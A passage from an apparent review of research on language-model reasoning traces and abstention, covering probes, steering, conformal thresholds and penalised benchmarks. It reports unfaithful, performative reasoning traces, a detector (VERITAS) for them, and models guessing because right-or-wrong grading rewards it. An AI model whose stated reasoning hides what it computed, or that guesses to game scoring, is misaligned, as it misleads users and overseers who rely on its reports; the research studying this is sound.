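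A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's final answer, even when that answer is wrong. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. R1's best probe matched the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answer were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually, at about the same pace as the reader.

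Boppana and colleagues measure performativity by how much faster the reader's accuracy rises over the trace than the probe's. If the probe goes from 80% to 100% and the reader from 30% to 100%, their gains are 0.2 and 0.7, so performativity is 0.5. A value near zero means that new text improves both about equally.

| Model | Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Probe and reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
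| | Forced answer and reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe and reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| | Forced answer and reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

R1's figures differ sharply between easy and hard questions, but GPT-OSS's figures on GPQA are still about half those on MMLU. Some of the gap may also arise because the reader's instructions favour "N/A" over an early guess.

Smaller models seem to rely more on the trace. On MMLU, the best probe averaged 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and 73.4% for a 32-billion-parameter version.

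The probe might be solving the questions itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%, which is about chance. This is weak evidence, since no probe can predict random labels for new questions. The forced answers are better evidence because they come from the model itself. They show that the model can use the early information when it has to, but not whether it relies on that information in an uninterrupted run.

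### Checking an answer that is already there

A model could have a probable answer early and spend the rest of the trace testing it, as a person might check mental arithmetic on paper. An early answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the rest of the trace is a performance. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38 R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. Software that stopped the trace at 90% could have returned the wrong answer.

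In a contrasting example, the model was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% from the start and didn't change, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Going through the options could still have been a check that found nothing wrong, although "recall" is a misleading description of it.

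Stopping a trace early gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining text improves accuracy. Once the probe's confidence passes a threshold, software ends the trace and takes the probe's answer. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. For R1, a 95% threshold on MMLU saved 68% of tokens and an 80% threshold on GPQA saved 50%, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy. The omitted text therefore made little difference to accuracy. But training that rewarded correct answers and did not penalize length would still encourage longer traces to gain the remaining 3%, unless that loss comes from the probe misreading the model's internal states.

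*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models return to an answer they already have. It counts answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Across three 32-billion-parameter models and five question sets, 84–89% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, and they proposed it 4.7 to 8.6 times on average. The remaining traces contained more than one answer, so going back sometimes produces a new candidate.

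These counts can't show whether a particular repetition was a real check. To test this, one could plant an error just before the model goes over its answer again and see whether it finds the error.

### Backtracking and confidence

In data from Boppana and colleagues, backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as frequent in traces where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout as in other traces. For R1, 215 of 522 MMLU traces met this threshold. They had 0.020 such changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues report that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the rates support a weaker claim, that they are more common in those traces.

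The timing is less consistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and the results changed substantially with the size of the shift and the number of steps.

Cheng and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence affects backtracking. After each answer proposal, they appended "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the average rating, weighting each digit by its probability. They computed a confidence direction from the difference in average activations between high and low ratings. This measures confidence by the model's own rating, which, as we saw, can track its readiness to commit better than it tracks correctness. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier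 ones.

They then steered each model both ways at the end of a proposal and measured the probability that the next token was a backtracking word such as "Wait". In a separate test, they steered the confidence rating. The table gives the distance between the effects of steering up and steering down:

| Model | Direction | Probability of backtracking | Rating, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.585 | 4.7 |
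| | Commitment | 0.556 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 0.645 | 4.3 |
| | Commitment | 0.641 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Confidence | 0.744 | 6.1 |
| | Commitment | 0.814 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as a direction built for that purpose, but the commitment direction has little effect on ratings. The two directions are almost perpendicular. The commitment direction may mainly affect the choice of the next word, since it maps to tokens such as "However" and "But".

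Steering towards confidence from a mid-trace proposal onwards shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average, and steering away from confidence lengthened it by 2,511, with little change in accuracy. Gentler steering from the start shortened traces by 8–20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. These accuracy differences amount to only a few attempts, but they fit the idea that some early doubt is useful.

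Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering shows what effects this direction can have, but not how much a model relies on it in normal use. Without steering, a proposal's position along the direction correlated with whether the model then stopped for Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not for R1-Distill (0.00).

### Hedges at each step

Most hedges in a trace don't involve a change of course. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording of each step matches the model's confidence at that step. Nobody has an independent measure of that confidence, so they used three estimates:

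- Hidden states: Final-layer activations determine how the current step relates to the previous one, and the method uses this to combine the step's token probabilities into a local confidence. It then mixes in the confidence from earlier steps, so that early doubt carries forward. With equal weights, an earlier value of 0.4 and a local value of 0.9 give 0.65.
- Token probabilities: This estimate averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the top few candidates for each token. It is high when one candidate dominates, because the others are then very improbable. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, and an even split gives 0.7. The researchers divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1.
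- Resampling: The model writes ten new continuations from the text before the step, and a judge model counts how many are consistent with the original step.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. On short texts, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.88. As in cMFG, the score for a question set depends on the gap between decisiveness and confidence, but it covers only the range of confidence the model uses.

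Averaged over five question sets, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 0.77 with hidden states, 0.78 with token probabilities and 0.66 with resampling. QwQ-32B scored 0.73, 0.76 and 0.67. These scores are hard to interpret because a model that always expresses the same certainty can score well when its confidence stays in a narrow range, and because the division by 8 affects the size of every gap for the second estimate.

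Rank correlations avoid both problems. Across steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with token-probability confidence, 0.21 with the hidden-state estimate and 0.16 with resampling. The resampling figure may be low partly because a solution can continue in several equally good ways, so a new continuation can differ from the original even when the model is not uncertain.

Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, the Llama version sounded much less decisive than the original (0.46 against 0.80), but its hidden-state confidence was slightly higher (0.89 against 0.84). Faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53 for the Llama version and from 0.88 to 0.64 for the Qwen2.5 version. Because these models were trained on another model's text, they may have learned R1's expressions of doubt without becoming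 less confident internally. Training on R1's traces doesn't always lower faithfulness. On expert-level questions, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on them had a faithfulness score of 0.79 with token probabilities, compared with 0.55 for the standard reasoning version. Prompts that asked for faithful hedging raised accuracy but left faithfulness about the same.

Boppana and colleagues' probe measures confidence in the final answer, while Gani and colleagues' estimates measure confidence in the steps. This difference may explain why Gani and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' finding that models change course more often when the probe is less confident. A model can assign high probability to the words "Wait, that may be wrong" while having low confidence in its answer. An appropriate hedge would then count as unfaithful.

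### How the answer draws on the trace

After the trace, the model writes an answer for the user, often with a short explanation. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the trace each answer token attends to. It summarises each token's attention by a centroid, the attention-weighted average position in the trace, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For example, a token with 80% of its attention at 0.2 and 20% at 0.9 has a centroid of 0.34.

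In correct solutions to school word problems, the attention centroid usually moved forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer, and attention kept returning to a few key steps, such as the problem's constraints and the conclusion. Three people looked for this pattern in 200 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. They found it in 159 of the 171 correct solutions and 3 of the 26 incorrect ones, and disagreed on the remaining three of the 200.

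Chen and colleagues used the pattern to choose examples for steering, which raised accuracy on the same kind of problem by up to 2.6 percentage points, from 85.8% to 88.4%. Steering with ordinary examples reached 87.5%, so the pattern accounts for at most about a third of the gain.

The labels here measure correctness, not faithfulness. An answer that restates a solution in order will probably draw on the trace in order, even if the model had settled on the result before writing the trace. Conversely, in one case a long and cluttered trace reached the right result, but attention wandered during the answer and the model gave a wrong one.

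### Translating activations into words

A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, instead translates an activation into words from the model's own vocabulary. It estimates how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final layer $L$, both at that position and later:

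$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a probability for each token. These probabilities indicate which tokens the activation makes the model more likely to produce. In the ferry example, "1974" might rank highly before the trace mentions any year. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged over ordinary text, it can miss effects that depend on a particular context.

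Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector of unfaithful traces, VERITAS, on this lens:

1. They divide each trace into five phases and average its activations in every phase and layer.
2. They take pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, and compute the average difference in activations.
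3. The lens identifies the words that best match each difference. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" pointed towards faithful traces.
4. For a new trace, they measure how strongly the activations match these words and how the matches change across layers and phases. A simple classifier turns the measurements into a verdict.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful traces and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, for which chance is 0.5. Averaging their results over five datasets gives:

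| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model judging the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Probe on the last token of the trace | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

VERITAS did best on BonaFide (0.85 and 0.88) and worst on biomedical questions (0.64 and 0.62). These scores may be slightly inflated because they come from the best-scoring combination of measurements.

What the detector learns depends on how its traces were labelled. BonaFide has 1,016 traces that all follow a misleading hint, and each label depends on whether the trace acknowledges the hint. A detector could therefore succeed on BonaFide by recognising from the activations that the text mentions a hint. In the other four datasets, expert annotators decided which traces were faithful.

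Wang and colleagues also obtained their activations by running finished traces through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of those traces. For those traces, the activations show how a second model processes the text, and can't reveal anything the first model computed but left out. A classifier trained on the text alone would be the natural comparison, since all the information specific to a trace comes from its text and the question. Their comparisons included trained probes on activations and several untrained methods, but no text-only classifier.

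## Abstention as a decision, and how scoring shapes it

Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that its answer for the *Marta Lind*'s launch year is right. Whether it should answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Someone settling a bet in a pub may find a 60% guess useful, but an insurer filling in a policy may prefer "I don't know".

### Chow's rule

Give a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

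$$p - (1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of $L = 3$, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At 60% confidence, answering would earn $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$ on average, so it should abstain. With $L = 1$, the threshold is 50%, and the same answer is worth giving. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and with no penalty it drops to zero.

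Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived this rule for pattern-recognition machines that may reject unclear patterns. If the penalty is 1 for an error and a smaller amount $r$ for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds $r$. Setting $r = 1/(1+L)$ gives the threshold above.

Papers on language models express the same rule on other scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Other work gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Both are the original scale stretched or shifted, with $t = L/(1+L)$, so answering has the higher expected score when $p$ exceeds $t$. The scoring supplies only an incentive, so a model that misjudges $p$ can follow the rule perfectly and still lose points.

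### Coverage and selective risk

When a model may abstain, coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and selective risk is its error rate on those questions. If the model's confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct, it can nearly always lower its risk by attempting fewer questions, so neither measure means much without the other. A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage.

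Models A and B from the section on calibration show what gives the curve its shape. Each got six of ten questions right, A with a confidence of 0.6 throughout and B with 0.9 on its right answers and 0.5 on its wrong ones. If each withholds its least confident answers first and breaks ties at random, the average selective risks are:

| Coverage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% |
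| 80% | 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |

Abstaining does not help Model A, the calibrated one, but Model B can avoid every error by declining four questions. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences.

Calibration does matter when software compares the confidence directly with Chow's threshold. With $L = 0.8$ the threshold is 44%. B gives its wrong answers 50% confidence, which is above the threshold, so it answers every question and scores $6 - 3.2 = 2.8$ when it could have scored 6. Recalibration would fix this for B but can't help A. At $L = 3$, A can do no better than decline all ten questions and score zero.

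Often nobody can assign a value to $L$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't require one, in which the developer sets a limit on selective risk and the model answers as many questions as that limit allows. The developer still has to choose the threshold from a finite sample, and a threshold that meets the limit on a few hundred test questions may do so by chance.

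### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods allow for that luck, and they don't need calibrated probabilities. They work with any score that tends to be higher for right answers, such as stated confidence or semantic entropy with its sign reversed. Say a developer wants the model to give a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions:

1. Run the model on 199 questions with known answers, and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
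2. Find the lowest threshold that leaves at most nine wrong answers above it.
3. On new questions, answer only when the score is above that threshold.

The limit is nine because $(9+1)/200 = 0.05$. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is itself an answered error.

To see why this works, add the new question to the 199 and consider the lowest threshold that leaves at most ten answered errors among all 200. If each of the 200 is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new question is one of those errors is at most 10/200, or 5%. The developer's threshold leaves at most nine errors among the 199, and so at most ten among the 200, which means it is at least as high as this lowest threshold. Raising a threshold only turns answers into abstentions, so the 5% limit also holds for the developer's threshold.

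The limit applies to the share of all questions that the model answers incorrectly, not to the error rate among the answers it gives. Suppose the model gets 60 of the 199 questions wrong when it answers them all, and the tenth-highest score among those 60 is 0.82. Answering only above 0.82 leaves nine errors, or 4.5% of all questions. Those nine errors are a tenth of the answers if 90 clear the threshold and nearly half if only 20 do, but the 5% guarantee holds in both cases. A user who sees only the answers could easily mistake the 5% for their error rate.

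The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the 200 questions is equally likely. A developer who sets the threshold on trivia and then deploys the model on legal questions has no guarantee. Even with exchangeable data, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 199 can give a threshold that does somewhat worse. An uninformative score doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the model decline many questions it could have answered.

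### The singleton bound

If declining is sometimes the better choice, why do models guess so readily? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation, which *Nature* published in a later version in April 2026, has three premises:

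1. Pretraining produces a model that makes errors on facts with no pattern behind them.
2. Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy when the model lacks such a fact.
3. Developers train and select models on tests graded this way, so the guessing survives.

Birthdays illustrate the first premise. No rule links a name to a date, so a model can reliably give only the birthdays that its training text contained. An estimate due to Alan Turing uses singletons, the items that appear exactly once, to predict how often a new item will turn up. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people who appear nowhere else in the sample, the chance that the next statement from the same source concerns somebody new is about 20%. A base model, which has only been pretrained, imitates its source and states a date about as often as the source would. For a person who wasn't in the training text,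 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

The formal version assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and that the training data contain no errors. Let $s$ be the singletons' share of the $N$ training examples and $E$ the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With probability at least 99%, the base model's error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

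where $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. With 10,000 examples the third term is about 0.90, so the bound is empty. With 100 million it is about 0.015, and a singleton share of 20% then implies an error rate of at least 18%, less $\delta$.

The theorem uses singletons to estimate how much lies outside the training data. It does not quite imply that models get facts wrong if they saw them only once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an algorithm exists whose error rate is close to $s$, so the bound is nearly tight in this idealised setting.

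Much of the argument depends on the miscalibration term, $\delta$. It is computed by taking all the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and comparing their total probability under the model with their total under the training distribution. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because such text is rare in the training data. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower its loss. Later training doesn't necessarily keep it there. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and note that a database that replies "I don't know" to anything outside it never hallucinates.

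An earlier proof, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or abstentions. Either version of the proof is difficult to apply to a real model because the unseen share and the miscalibration both have to be estimated indirectly, as *Innovation* (2026) notes. Not all errors come from missing facts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

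### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

The second premise is Chow's rule with $L = 0$, so any chance of being right justifies answering, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

Two hypothetical models know the answers to the same 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses at them and gets four right.

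| Scoring | Declines when it doesn't know | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 60 | 64 |
| $L = 1$ | 60 | 28 |
| $L = 3$ | 60 | −44 |

Accuracy ranks the guesser first, even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the other model gave none. Grading by accuracy also counts against methods for catching errors. For example, a check might ask each question twice and withhold the answer when the two replies disagree. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the check withholds 8 of its right answers and 12 of its wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would drop the check, even though it raises the score from −20 to 8 when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 3.

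To support the third premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, and its grading instructions may still lead to a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer that contains a falsehood. This shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly developers respond to them. That step seems to me the least documented, though few people doubt that benchmark scores matter when a model is launched.

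### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues' remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to put the scoring rule into the prompts of existing mainstream tests. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. (The preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula, $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence threshold, gives 3.)

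They want the rule stated because a hidden threshold favours a cautious model if it turns out to be high and a bold one if it turns out to be low. When the threshold is stated, the best policy is always to answer exactly when confidence exceeds it. They call this behavioural calibration. An examiner can test it by checking accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for its confidence.

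The *Nature* version tests four frontier models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to Moon's summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Each model was therefore right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

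In other experiments, models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave eleven frontier models questions on which an error cost up to 100 points. At that highest penalty, a model should have been 99% sure before answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 on school word problems, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam. The models it tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered almost everything. Instructing them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

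Wang and colleagues then applied Chow's rule with software that withheld any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. On a scale adjusted for penalty size, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

They take the gains as a sign that the models know their own uncertainty and fail to act on it, but I think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. All ten scores stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher, and any rule that withheld more answers could have produced much of the gain. The stated confidences were also far too high on this test, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85.

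### A rise in abstention without a threshold

An open rubric gives a model both permission to abstain and a threshold for doing so, and Moon's own experiments separate the two. Moon tested twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each on 1,000 trivia and general-knowledge questions. The prompt stated the reward for abstaining, and some versions added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

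At a 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91% on the questions used for this comparison. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% called for more caution, yet the models abstained slightly less. Abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some checkpoints declined questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence can justify under the rule. In the worst case, this inconsistency affected 40% of the questions.

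Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain why these models fail to follow the threshold. On average, they barely responded to it even when Moon told them how likely an answer was to be correct. The prompt showed a candidate answer, stated that it had, for example, an 80% chance of being correct, added the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure of response to the threshold where strict rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Even a response that changed only gradually with the stated probability could have scored about 0.22.

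The models are small, and the four in the *Nature* study did abstain more at higher thresholds. But a large model can also respond to the rule without following it correctly. Moon cites a 2026 experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%.

Applying the threshold $t$ outside the model guarantees that coverage won't rise as $t$ rises. Moon recalibrated P(True) on graded answers and had software withhold any answer that scored below the threshold. When the graded answers were to the test questions themselves, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%. When the graded answers came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it did worse than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 75%. A conformal threshold would lose its guarantee after the same change of dataset.

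Training hasn't solved the problem yet either. A 7-billion-parameter model that Moon trained on decisions at two thresholds didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. When trained on four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often disagreed with the rule used in training. Moon also describes a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model responded only weakly when told the penalty for errors. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a threshold applied from outside the model when the penalty was high. A developer who knows the penalty in advance may do better to train a model for it than to state it in the prompt.

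### Does the scoring cause the guessing?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model has to produce some continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so guessing is all it can do, whether or not guessing is rewarded. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and one added line was enough to make Moon's models write an abstention nine times out of ten. The argument is more useful as a reminder that a model needs information about its own errors to abstain at the right moments, and changing the scoring does not by itself supply that information.

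A more serious objection is that nobody has isolated the effect of incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a bad incentive as causes, but don't separate them empirically. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) lists the idea that rewards favour answering as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign different rewards and measure falsehoods, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions.

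Damani and colleagues came close to such an experiment by training the same model with and without a calibration reward. Their results show that rewards can change how a model handles uncertainty. It is still unknown how much of the guessing in today's commercial models comes from rewards, because developers change data, rewards and tests together.

Even if the causal account is right, open rubrics differ from ordinary use. Someone who asks when a ship was launched doesn't say how heavily to penalize a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties reflecting real harm are impractical, since harm varies with the problem, the application and the user, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. A model could learn to follow every stated threshold without learning which one to apply when none is stated, so someone, at present the developer, has to choose a default.

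Scoring by three outcomes also has no category for a hedged answer such as "probably 1974", so a grader has to treat it as a flat assertion or as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme "a false trichotomy" but defend it as an improvement on two outcomes. They worry about going further because numerical confidence can sound absurd, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

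A stated confidence does have one advantage that a bare decision lacks. Suppose a model states confidence $q$, and software answers on its behalf at every threshold $t$ below $q$, using the scale with $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns

$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

and a wrong one earns $-\tfrac{1}{2}q^2$. Both are exactly half of the reward that Damani and colleagues used, $y - (q-y)^2$. Their reward therefore tests a model's abstention decisions at every threshold at once. Moon mentions the general result, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores like these. A calibrated number, like a good hedge, leaves the threshold to the reader.

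### Scores on a test that penalises errors

Some benchmarks already subtract points for errors. AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, tests models on business, law, health, science, the humanities and software without letting them look anything up. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so $L = 1$ and the threshold is 50%. When the test was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

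As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the earlier *AA-Omniscience*, where GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third. We can work out why from the published figures if we count the occasional partial answer as unanswered. The last two rows show what the models would score per 100 questions if they gave the same answers under higher penalties.

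| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Coverage | 63% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 7% | 24% |
| Net score ($L = 1$) | 54 | 46 |
| With $L = 3$ | about 45 | about 2 |
| With $L = 9$ | about 18 | about −130 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but nearly a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable scores nine points higher, but at $L = 3$ it does barely better than a model that never answers.

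The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, so a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. This is easy to confuse with selective risk. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the earlier version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

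The recalculated scores are based on the assumption that a model wouldn't change its behaviour under a new penalty. Fable might decline far more questions if it were told that it would lose nine points for each error. We can't tell from the published scores whether the questions it declined would be the ones it would otherwise get wrong.

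## Recognising unanswerable questions, with and without reasoning

Whether a question can be answered is separate from how sure a model is of its answer. Suppose someone asks how long a ferry takes to travel 45 km but doesn't give its speed. A model may assume 30 km/h and reply "90 minutes". It may also state 95% confidence because its arithmetic is correct, and if ten samples all assume the same speed, they will agree.

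The chance of being right is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \Pr(\text{question has an answer}) \times \Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{it has one})$$

If the first factor is 0.3 and the second is 0.95, confidence should be their product, about 0.29, and a model with a 75% threshold would withhold the answer. The threshold fails when the stated confidence reflects only the second factor, because 0.95 is above 75%.

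*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the information supplied supports exactly one answer. A question can fail this test because it omits a necessary fact, such as a speed, and so has many possible answers, or because its facts contradict each other and it has none. The definition is too strict for requests such as "name a desert animal", which have several equally good answers.

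### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 answerable and unanswerable questions. It sorts the reasons for abstaining into six scenarios. Four resemble the ferry examples in the first section: unknown answers, false premises, missing context and unclear intent. The other two are questions about events after the model's training and questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint. For three mathematics and science datasets, *AbstentionBench* creates unanswerable versions of the problems by deleting everything before the final question.

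A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified whether each response was an abstention. It counted caveats, requests for clarification and partial answers as abstentions, as well as "I don't know", and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing Llama's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science, although s1.1 was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart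 on the answerable questions in those subjects.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating another model's traces, so the 24% doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers published a checkpoint after each training stage. The model abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

### Tests on newer models

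OpenAI and Google have since replaced the main closed models in AbstentionBench (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and the open Qwen and OLMo models also have newer versions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set of school mathematics problems, with a prompt warning that information might be missing.

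The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute this difference to reasoning training. But their main statistic is the gap between the two abilities, so the same pattern could appear if reasoning improved answers and left abstention unchanged.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at high reasoning effort on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question offered four answers and an "I abstain" option. In one version, one of the four answers was correct. The second version replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The first column below is derived from their published scores.

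| Model | Right, answer present | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | about 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
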